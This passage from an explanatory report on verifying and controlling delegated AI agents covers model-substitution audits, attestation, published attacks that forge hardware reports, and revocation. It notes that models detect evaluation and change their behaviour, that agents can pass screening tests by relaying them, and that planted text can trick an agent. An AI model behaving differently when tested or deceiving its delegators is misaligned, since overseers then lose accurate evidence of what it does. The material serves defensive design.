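The researchers tried this on two models with publicly available weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9 per cent for any of the 26 honest endpoints. To simulate cheating, they mixed in answers from cheaper models. When one answer in ten came from a cheaper model, the audit had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took a few minutes of computing.

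The one substitute that almost escaped detection was the previous release of the same model, which the researchers accessed through its developer's own platform. With typical user settings, the audit never detected it when it supplied one answer in ten, and did so only 7 per cent of the time when it supplied one in four. When the same release came from another provider and supplied one answer in ten, the audit detected it 69 per cent of the time. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence against substitution by a close relative of the advertised model than by a very different one.

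The method also can't audit a closed model, because the auditor needs its own copy of the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods also need access that customers of closed models don't have. It proposes checking the summaries of a model's reasoning instead. The planning agent may get even less evidence, since a legal opinion also reflects the firm's prompts, documents and editing.

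An attester could instead return as an ordinary customer, with new contracts that look like everyone else's. The firm then couldn't tell which contracts were tests, so it couldn't reserve its strong model for them. If the firm had switched completely to the cheap model, a test of 20 hidden contracts with a pass mark of 16 would expose it 98 per cent of the time. Catching a firm that uses the cheap model for only one contract in ten would still take hundreds of hidden contracts.

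### Passing a test with someone else's answer

An agent can pass a screening challenge by forwarding it to a stronger agent and returning the answer. The challenge then shows that the agent can get the answer, not that it can work it out itself. Similarly, a beginner playing two chess grandmasters by post can win one game or draw both by copying each one's moves to the other.

Often that is all the delegator needs. The company wants a correct legal opinion, and if the legal agent will consult the same specialist about the real contract, the test gave an accurate forecast. Forbidding this would rule out delegation itself. But there are several situations in which the relay matters:

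- **The agent forwards only the test.** If the specialist charges $50 a question, the legal agent may pay for five test answers and then handle the real contracts alone.
- **The work is confidential.** Forwarding an invented test contract harms nobody, but forwarding the company's contract sends it to a firm the company hasn't approved.
- **The delegator wants a second opinion.** If the lawyer and the auditor secretly consult the same agent, the auditor may miss every mistake it was hired to catch.
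- **The supply may stop.** An agent that depends on an undisclosed specialist loses its ability when the specialist closes or raises its price.

A time limit is a poor defence. The reversed CAPTCHA's limit of 15 seconds per answer would keep out people, but another AI agent could answer in time. An attester could instead run the legal agent on its own computers and block outside connections. This would show what the agent can do alone, but it would also cut off the case database, and perhaps the model itself if the agent reaches it over the internet. It would be better for the firm to declare which outside services its agent uses, so that the attester can allow only those and list them in the attestation as conditions of the test. This prevents an undeclared relay during the test but not afterwards, so the planning agent still needs some evidence of what runs when it sends the real contract.

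### Proving which software is running

Remote attestation is hardware-backed proof of which software is running on a distant machine. It relies on an enclave, a protected area that is supposed to keep a running program safe even from whoever controls the computer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how it works on AMD's server processors:

1. **Measure.** When the protected program starts, a security processor inside the chip records a measurement of its initial memory. The measurement is a digital fingerprint, so a change to the program produces a different one.
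2. **Sign.** The security processor puts the measurement in a report, along with the versions of its own basic software, and signs the report with a key unique to the chip.
3. **Verify.** The customer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to AMD, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
4. **Trust.** Only then does the customer send confidential data or the keys to unlock it.

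A hardware report identifies a program by its measurement but doesn't show what the program can do, since even an agent that knows no German law has a measurement. The attester therefore has to sign a single statement that contains both the test result and the measurement, such as "the software with measurement 7f3a got 91 of 100 contracts right". If the planning agent later receives a genuine hardware report containing 7f3a, it can match the score to the software it is about to use.

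The measurement has to cover everything that affected the score. If the program loads its AI model after it starts, the model isn't part of the initial memory, so the program must check the model file's fingerprint itself. It must also check prompts and settings such as reasoning effort in the same way. Even identical software may perform differently in real use than in a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

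Attested TLS, which combines remote attestation with the encryption used for secure websites, is also vulnerable to relays. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a customer could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

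### How researchers have forged hardware reports

Anyone who extracts a trusted signing key from a chip can sign a report for software that isn't running. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did this with a device built for less than $1,000 and placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. An enclave's memory is encrypted, but on these servers the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers matched these repeats to recover a key from an Intel machine with all its security updates. They could then sign reports for programs with no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which matters because large AI models usually run on graphics processors.

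According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, to the same repeating encryption.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, in which a device stops some new data from reaching the memory, so the processor goes on using old data. The encryption can't reveal this, because old data decrypts as well as new data. On Intel's TDX system, the researchers used the attack to forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the server as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

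Other attacks need no physical access. AMD gives each version of its security software a different signing key, so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign as a new one. The chip derives these keys by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, which is infeasible to reverse. Newer versions use fewer hashes, so older keys can be calculated from a newer key, but not the reverse. In the BadFuse attack, Shen and Qin extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They could then calculate the key for any version, including one with every security fix.

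*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD processors. The attack redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that reads protected data from AMD processors but doesn't forge reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both as attacks by a rogue cloud host.

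| Attack | Physical access? | Control the attacker needs | Forged reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Yes | Operating system | Yes, on Intel |
| DDRop | Yes | Server | Yes, on Intel TDX |
| BadFuse | No | Host software and firmware | Yes, on AMD EPYC Milan |
| Mior | No | Hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Yes, on AMD |
| Skyfall | No | Privileged software on the host | No |

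For a delegator, it therefore matters who owns the machine. If the legal firm runs its agent on a server in its own office, it has all the access in the table, so the hardware report is weak evidence if the firm is determined to cheat. If the agent runs in a large cloud company's data centre, the firm would normally need the company's help or a way to break in to get that access. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about guarded data centres and physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to verify where a chip is, or to accept only chips from an approved list. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to prevent, so customers have to add such checks themselves.

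### What a proof of computation costs

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip. The legal firm would publish a fingerprint of its model and send a short proof with each answer, showing that this model produced that answer from that input. A customer can check the proof quickly, but Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, report that producing it takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. They note that even optimised systems handle only small or medium-sized models, such as those in the class of GPT-2, from 2019. If it cost $1 to run the legal agent's model for one review, the proof would cost $100 to $10,000, more than the $92 the company would pay for a good review.

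Many agents call a model through another company's API. The legal firm can't run such a model in an enclave or produce a proof about it, because it doesn't have the model. The company that has the model would need to change how it serves requests, which Grigor and colleagues consider infeasible for most large services.

For these agents, they recommend Web Proofs, which involve a notary. The legal firm and the notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model company, so neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text, but it signs a record of the exchange. The firm can then show selected parts to a customer and keep its prompts and passwords hidden. Their comparison includes these options:

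| Method | Suitable for | Whom the customer must trust | Cost compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave that runs the model | Models the firm runs itself | Chip maker | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Cryptographic proof | Very small models and tools | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Enclave that relays calls to an API | Public or less sensitive data | Chip maker and model company | About the same |
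| Web Proof | Calls to an API, including confidential ones | Notary and model company | 2 to 5 times |

A Web Proof would expose a legal firm that promised one model and called another. It wouldn't expose a model company that swapped models, because the method assumes the company is honest. The legal firm could also ask the model ten times and show the customer only the answer it preferred, with a valid proof.

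VET lists an agent's model and tools in an identity document, along with how to verify each one. An attester could include the document's fingerprint next to the test score, as it would a hardware measurement. Readers would still have to trust the attester for the score.

### Keeping attesters honest

An attester can lie, and the firm it tests has a reason to pay it to do so. Mittal wants attesters to work like notaries instead of judges. Each would publish the benchmark it used, the random seed that determined the questions, and a signed transcript of the test. Anyone could then repeat part of the test, which would expose an invented result.

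These records would go in a public log modeled on Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates issued by companies that vouch for websites' identities. Attackers have compromised some of these companies. Because the certificates are public, others can spot a false one, though the log doesn't ensure that the companies are honest.

The log is hard to rewrite because changing any old record would change a fingerprint that the operator has signed and published. The operator computes this fingerprint by taking the fingerprint of every record, combining them in pairs, and combining the results in pairs until only one remains. To prove that a record is in a log of a million, the operator has to supply only about 20 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. A dishonest operator might show different logs to different people, so independent witnesses can co-sign each version after checking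 that it is consistent with the ones they saw before.

A log exposes an attester that alters a result, but it may not expose one that chooses which results to publish. If the legal agent is right 80 per cent of the time, it has a 7 per cent chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 contracts right. If the attester runs ten such tests and publishes only the best one, the chance of a score that good rises to 51 per cent, and the published transcript is still genuine. Attesters could prevent this by logging every test before it starts, because nine tests with no published results would look suspicious.

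A biased choice of questions is harder to detect. An attester could test mostly on short, standard contracts, and repeating the test would give the same flattering score. Mittal accepts that a log can miss this kind of bias and that repeating tests costs money. Publishing the transcript also reveals the questions, so the attester needs new ones for its next test.

Mittal also suggests that attesters deposit a bond, which they would lose to a harmed customer if a repeat of the test showed that they had inflated a score. The bond may have to be large. Suppose a false attestation lets the legal firm charge $37 more for each of 1,000 reviews, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone exposes the fraud. The bond would have to exceed $370,000 to make the fraud unprofitable for the firm and the attester together:

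**0.1 × bond > 1,000 × $37**

Small honest attesters might not be able to afford that. They also shouldn't lose their bond over one disappointing repeat, since even an honestly reported 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true success rate about one time in 20.

Using several attesters helps if the delegator chooses them, because a legal firm choosing its own could approach ten and show only the three most favourable results. Mittal's last safeguard is for customers to compare an attester's predictions with how the work turned out. Collusion can still be profitable until customers have seen enough results. The planning agent can't grade a legal opinion, so someone at the company would have to pay a German lawyer to check a random sample. Without such checks, the company is trusting the attester's authority, as Mittal acknowledges for abilities that are expensive to retest.

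A thief who copies an attester's signing key can do as much damage as a dishonest attester. In PCM, one key signs messages, permissions and versions of the log, so a single leak lets the thief forge all three. Witnesses protect only the log. PCM can also require an extra signature on each version of the log, under a newer US standard designed to resist quantum computers, in case someone breaks the usual signature scheme.

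### False identities and easy work

If registering an agent is free, one firm can register a hundred and have them hire and praise each other. Mittal proposes that agents inherit some of their reputation from trusted agents that vouch for them, much as in EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks. Praise from a hundred unknown agents would then count for little. But the firm could still build up one agent's reputation honestly and then have that agent vouch for the others.

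A firm can also abandon a name that has a bad record. Mittal's design assumes that identities last long enough to build up a history, which isn't always true. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 had operators with no transparent identity, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper. A marketplace can tie each agent to a registered company or demand a deposit from newcomers. Both measures make a new name more expensive, but also make it harder for honest new firms to enter. The same measures matter for attesters, because three attestations provide little more assurance than one if the same person owns all three attesters.

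A real track record may consist of easy work. An agent that has correctly summarised 500 standard contracts has shown little about whether it can judge a negotiated liability clause. The firm that runs the agent may even have been its own customer. If a marketplace takes 5 per cent of each $2 job, the firm can buy 500 perfect reviews from itself for $50, because the rest of the money comes back to it.

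Keeping a separate record for each type of task would stop a reputation for summaries from counting towards legal judgement. Counting only independently checked jobs would remove most of the fake ones. Neither measure stops a firm from doing 100 small jobs well and then cheating on one worth $50,000. The deposit or the amount of checking should therefore depend on the value of the job, however long the agent's record is.

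## How is an attestation or a permission withdrawn?

Suppose the company falls out with the legal firm on Wednesday and cancels the legal agent's access to the contract. The company knows when it made that decision, but it has to notify every machine that might still accept the old token. Suppose instead that the legal firm moves its agent to a cheaper model on Wednesday. The agent's permissions still stand, but the signed statement that it gets 91 per cent of contracts right describes software that no longer runs, and perhaps nobody outside the firm knows about the change.

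### Three ways to cancel a permission

An issuer can withdraw an attestation or a permission by issuing tokens that expire quickly and then refusing to renew them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives a lifetime of five minutes as an example and notes that the renewals slow agents down. At that lifetime, a task that runs for a day would need 288 tokens. The issuer could instead publish a list of cancelled tokens, as the authorities that issue digital certificates do. *zk-X509* (2026) reports that most of these authorities update their lists every 24 hours, and some Korean ones only every 72. Alternatively, the verifier can ask the issuer whether a token is still valid every time somebody uses it.

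| Method | Delay | Cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that last five minutes | Up to 5 minutes | A renewal every five minutes | Work continues until the token expires, then stops |
| A list published daily | Up to 24 hours | One download covers many checks | The verifier uses its old list until the list expires |
| A live check at each use | About one lookup | A network request for every action | The verifier must refuse the action or allow it unchecked |

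A list is weaker still if the token's holder supplies it, because the holder can present an unexpired copy from before the cancellation. The contract store should download the list itself.

The right response to a network failure depends on the stakes. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), the component that executes actions refuses high-consequence ones when it can't get fresh revocation data, and any stored copy of that data must have a time limit. The contract store might therefore let the translation agent keep reading its six pages for a few minutes, while a bank would refuse payments.

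Even a short delay can matter a lot, because agents work fast. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts the limit on the damage as:

**unauthorised actions ≤ actions per second × seconds until the cancellation takes effect**

Parakhin's alternative is a credential that allows a fixed number of uses before the agent has to ask for another. If it allows 50 uses, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more, however fast it works. In a simulation of an agent that acted 100 times per tick, the simulation's unit of time, the four methods gave these results:

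| Method | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| Credential that lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Notice that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| Credential that allows 50 uses | 50 |

These figures mostly follow from the settings, so the simulation illustrates the formula and doesn't test it on real systems. The ranking also changes with the settings. In a slower simulation with a three-level delegation chain, direct notice did best, allowing 15 unauthorised actions on average, while the other methods allowed 30 to 35. The expiring credentials did that well partly because the revocation came only 20 ticks before they were due to expire. They lasted 120 ticks, so an earlier revocation could have left them usable for six times as long after it.

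A limit on uses suits minor, repeated actions such as database queries. It gives little protection when one action can do all the damage, as Parakhin acknowledges. In the sample banking policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give for AGENTCAP, a permission to send money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

### Cancelling everything further down the chain

If the company cancels the legal agent's token, the translation agent's token has to stop working too. Otherwise the legal agent could pass its access to a helper in advance and keep reading through the helper after losing its own permission.

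In Yakung's ACAP draft, a child token can't expire later than its parent, but revoking the parent doesn't change the expiry time the issuer wrote into the child when signing it. The draft is wrong to infer from the cap that revoking a parent effectively expires all its descendants, even without a lookup. ACAP tokens last an hour by default and a day at most, so a child could expire most of a day after its parent is revoked.

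ACAP's separate rule for revocation does end the child. The issuer searches its records for every token whose list of ancestors includes the revoked one, and revokes those as well. A verifier then has to look up only the identifier of the token it is checking.

This leaves a gap if a developer follows the draft literally. Before creating a child token, the issuer must check the parent's signature and expiry, but the draft doesn't list a check for revocation. The legal agent could present its revoked token after the search had finished and receive a new, unrevoked child token. The draft does require a revocation check when a person has to approve the handover, so extending it to every handover would be easy.

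AGENTCAP avoids the search because its gateway checks every token in the chain for revocation each time, without reusing earlier results. Once the company cancels the legal agent's token, every chain that passes through it fails, including chains created afterwards. The check takes longer as the chain grows. This hardly matters inside one system, but between three firms each lookup could require another network request.

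A third approach withdraws authority automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which work only while the parent keeps proving that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the descendants lose their authority within a set time. A network failure has the same effect as a revocation, so it also stops agents that are working properly.

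A revocation can also cancel too much. Suppose the translation agent works for the legal firm on this contract and directly for the company on its staff handbook. *VERA* (2026) requires a revocation to name the handover it withdraws, so that an agent with another valid source of permission stays active. The translation agent would lose permission to work on the six pages but could still work on the handbook.

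### How a cancelled permission can last fifteen minutes

Firms often store a recent answer about a token to avoid asking again. Suppose the company has approved $200 for a sworn translator, and this permission has passed through the planning agent and the legal agent to the translation agent. A service at each of these three hops asks the hop above whether the permission is still valid, and reuses the answer for five minutes:

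| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:59:59 | The planning agent's service asks the company, which confirms the permission |
| 12:00:00 | The company cancels it |
| 12:04:58 | The legal agent's service asks the planning agent's, which repeats its stored answer |
| 12:09:57 | The translation agent's service asks the legal agent's, which does the same |
| 12:14:56 | The translation agent pays the $200 |

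No service used an answer for more than five minutes after receiving it, but the payment went through almost fifteen minutes after the cancellation. The delays add up:

**longest exposure = 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 minutes**

If each service refreshes its answer every five minutes, independently of the others, the average exposure is 7.5 minutes. Cancelling the permission again at 12:15 won't recover the money.

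The services mistakenly counted the answer's age from when they received it instead of from when the company gave it. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent infrastructure, proposes that every verification result carry its source, the time of the observation and how fresh it is. With that information, the legal agent's service would have seen at 12:04:58 that the answer was already 4 minutes and 59 seconds old and could be relied on for only one more second. The five-minute limit would then apply to the whole chain, however many hops it had. For a payment, the last service could also skip the chain and ask the company directly.

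### A delivered notice may change nothing

An issuer can send out cancellation notices instead of waiting for verifiers to ask. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a notice reaches a receiver but not the gateways that control access. They used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways to files and a database. An identity server sent each cancellation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways.

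The second receiver accepted the notice, stored it and confirmed delivery, so the sender had good reason to think the permission had been withdrawn. But the receiver's four gateways kept accepting the cancelled permission. They let through 112 of 225 later calls, and all 112 changed a file or a database. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused all 225.

The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two sets of machines because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the blocked gateways, so it cannot be used to estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment counted calls and did not time the cancellation in seconds, and Parakhin's delays are in simulated ticks, so neither shows how quickly a company could cut off an agent in practice.

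Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. When the cancellation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways refused them all. When the cancellation failed to reach them, the agent made 344 calls and changed something 145 times. The company should therefore wait for each gateway to confirm that it now refuses the token, and check that no further changes occur. Short expiry is a useful backstop, since a gateway that never receives the cancellation will still reject an expired token.

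### When an attestation stops being true

Drift is a change in an agent's ability while its published description stays the same. The firm may have replaced the model, rewritten the prompt or dropped a case database. Ability can also decline without any change to the agent, if a new judgment alters how German courts treat liability clauses.

An expiry date limits how long customers can rely on an outdated score. If the attester tests the legal agent on 1 December and the firm switches models on the 5th, customers could rely on the old score for up to 26 more days under an attestation valid for 30 days. At $50 for each new question, a monthly test of 100 contracts would cost $60,000 a year, or $300 each if split among 200 customers.

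A smaller test may miss a drop in the agent's performance. Suppose its true success rate falls from 92 to 80 per cent. On a test of 20 contracts with a pass mark of 16, it would still pass 63 per cent of the time. On a test of 100 contracts with a pass mark of 87, it would pass only 5 per cent of the time, while an agent still at 92 per cent would fail about 3 per cent of the time.

Re-testing after every version change is more precise than re-testing on a fixed date, but someone has to notice the change. The legal firm knows when it edits its own prompt, but it has a reason not to report the edit, since a bad new score would lose it business. It may not know when the company that supplies its model changes something. Hardware reports and hidden tests could reveal some unannounced changes, but neither would catch them all, so an attestation needs an expiry date even if the firm promises to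 announce new versions.

### Letting the evidence set the permission

Most systems keep permissions and test results apart. An agent whose attestation has lapsed can therefore keep all the access it received because of it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper by Mehdi Shajari from November 2026, connects the two in a system called ACCA. In the contract review it would work like this:

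1. The company sets a ceiling, which is the most the legal agent may ever do. Here that includes sending a finished opinion straight to the buyer.
2. ACCA collects evidence and counts only what is both valid and applicable. A test result is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the assumptions behind it still hold, for example that the agent still runs the tested model.
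3. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "reliable on German liability clauses".
4. The company's policy turns the supported claims into a current permission, which may be narrower than the ceiling but never wider.

A graph records what depends on what:

**tested model → test result → reliability claim → permission to send opinions unreviewed**

If the firm replaces the model, the old result is still a valid record of a test that took place, but it no longer applies because the test was of different software. Without other evidence, the claim is then unsupported, and the policy might allow the agent only to write drafts for a lawyer to check. A new judgment on liability clauses could have the same effect even if the agent hasn't changed. Better evidence can later restore the permission.

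An agent can sometimes keep some or all of its permissions after an update. Shajari suggests three responses, which a company can combine. It can restrict the agent until it passes a new test, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the original test explicitly covered this kind of update. If the legal firm changes only how its agent handles tax questions, the agent might lose its permission for tax work but keep its permission for liability clauses.

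ACCA also numbers each version of an agent's authority. Every approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved, and a gateway rejects the action if the number has changed by the time the action arrives. This stops actions that were approved before the agent's authority was restricted but were still waiting in a queue.

Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The company's role fell to a trader, who had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order:

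| Change | What ACCA did |
|---|---|
| A less-tested model replaced the old one | It reduced the agent's authority |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | It cut the order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and ended live trading |
| The market returned to normal | It restored the earlier authority |
| The market moved, under a more tolerant policy | It set the limit at $5,000 and allowed live trading |
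| The theme of the dashboard changed | Nothing |
| An order approved before a restriction arrived after it | The gateway rejected it without calling the broker |

Recalculating an agent's authority took about 3.6 microseconds in a security set-up, not the trading one. This excludes time spent on the network, the AI model and gathering evidence.

The tests show that the prototype follows its own rules. Shajari designed both the system and the scenarios, and did not compare ACCA with a well-built alternative. More importantly, the tests fed each change directly into ACCA, so they don't measure how many real changes it would miss or how long it would take to detect one. The agent keeps its old authority until ACCA receives a report of the change. That is a serious limit for the contract review, where the model runs on another firm's computers. ACCA is a good way to act on reported drift, but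 the company still needs hidden tests or hardware reports to detect it.

### What happens to work already under way

By Wednesday the legal agent may have read half the contract, sent six pages to the translator and ordered a paid search of court records. Revoking its token affects only what it tries next. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that some disclosures can't be undone. An agent that has read the contract still has the text, as Parakhin also notes.

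Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that cancellation in A2A and MCP is a request to stop, which doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In their example, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a message already in another firm's queue still triggers the action.

They propose to close each route in turn. The issuer first stops creating new authority under the cancelled permission. Every service that could still act on it then sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any further action under that permission. Finally, the services account for everything in progress, including messages in transit between services. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout cannot change it to success.

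The tests involved no outside services. A late action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. It also went through when the issuer stopped granting new authority but no service had a fence. The action was blocked in both runs with a fence. The method works only if every service cooperates, and a service that offers no way to check or block its pending work can't give the company the proof it needs.

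How the company should handle unfinished work depends on why it withdrew the permission or the attestation. If it suspects that an attacker controls the legal agent, it should stop all the agent's work, because even a harmless-looking draft may contain planted text. If only the attestation has lapsed, the agent could finish its draft under supervision, without the power to send or pay for anything, and a German lawyer could check the result. This wastes less work, and the lawyer's verdict may help show whether the agent has actually got worse.

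The company could also hand the job to another legal agent. The new agent needs its own grant, since reusing the old token would defeat the revocation. It also needs a list of what the previous agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the same identifier across repeated attempts at one operation, so that a service can recognise the second attempt. Without that identifier, the new agent might order and pay for the same court search again.

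### False alarms and malicious reports

A system that cuts agents off quickly will sometimes cut off good ones. Suppose an attester re-tests 1,000 agents with the 100-contract test, and 10 of them have fallen from 92 to 80 per cent. Nearly all of those 10 fail, but so do about 28 of the 990 unchanged agents, so about three-quarters of the failures are false alarms. If the attester tests every agent that failed again with new questions, about nine of the worse agents fail again, and on average fewer than one of the unchanged ones does. The attester should therefore test an agent again after one failure, before anybody revokes its attestation.

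Attackers can exploit a quick response on purpose. AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after every anomaly, including every request that the system refuses. The scores after the first three are:

**0.8 → 0.56 → 0.39 → 0.27**

With the default settings, after the second anomaly the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it loses all access. It takes 79 normal actions to regain the trust lost through one anomaly. This is sensible if an attacker controls the agent. But an attacker who can only plant text in a document might trick a sound agent into making three forbidden requests. AGENTCAP would block all three and then shut the agent out, so the attacker would get no money but would still stop the contract review.

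Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and argues that the response should depend on the quality of the evidence. Proof that someone has tampered with the agent's software justifies cutting the agent off immediately. If the agent's behaviour is ambiguous, another source should confirm the problem first, and the restriction should cover only the work in doubt. Complaints also need confirmation, because a rival law firm could report the legal agent for mistakes it never made. The attester should ask for the disputed opinion and have a lawyer read it.

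While the lawyer reads it, the company can suspend the agent's riskiest permissions. *OpenAgenet* separates restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one, so a cleared agent could get its old credential back. Revocation in ACAP is permanent and also cancels every descendant token, so revoking the legal agent's token over a false report would mean issuing new tokens to the translator and every other agent below the legal agent.
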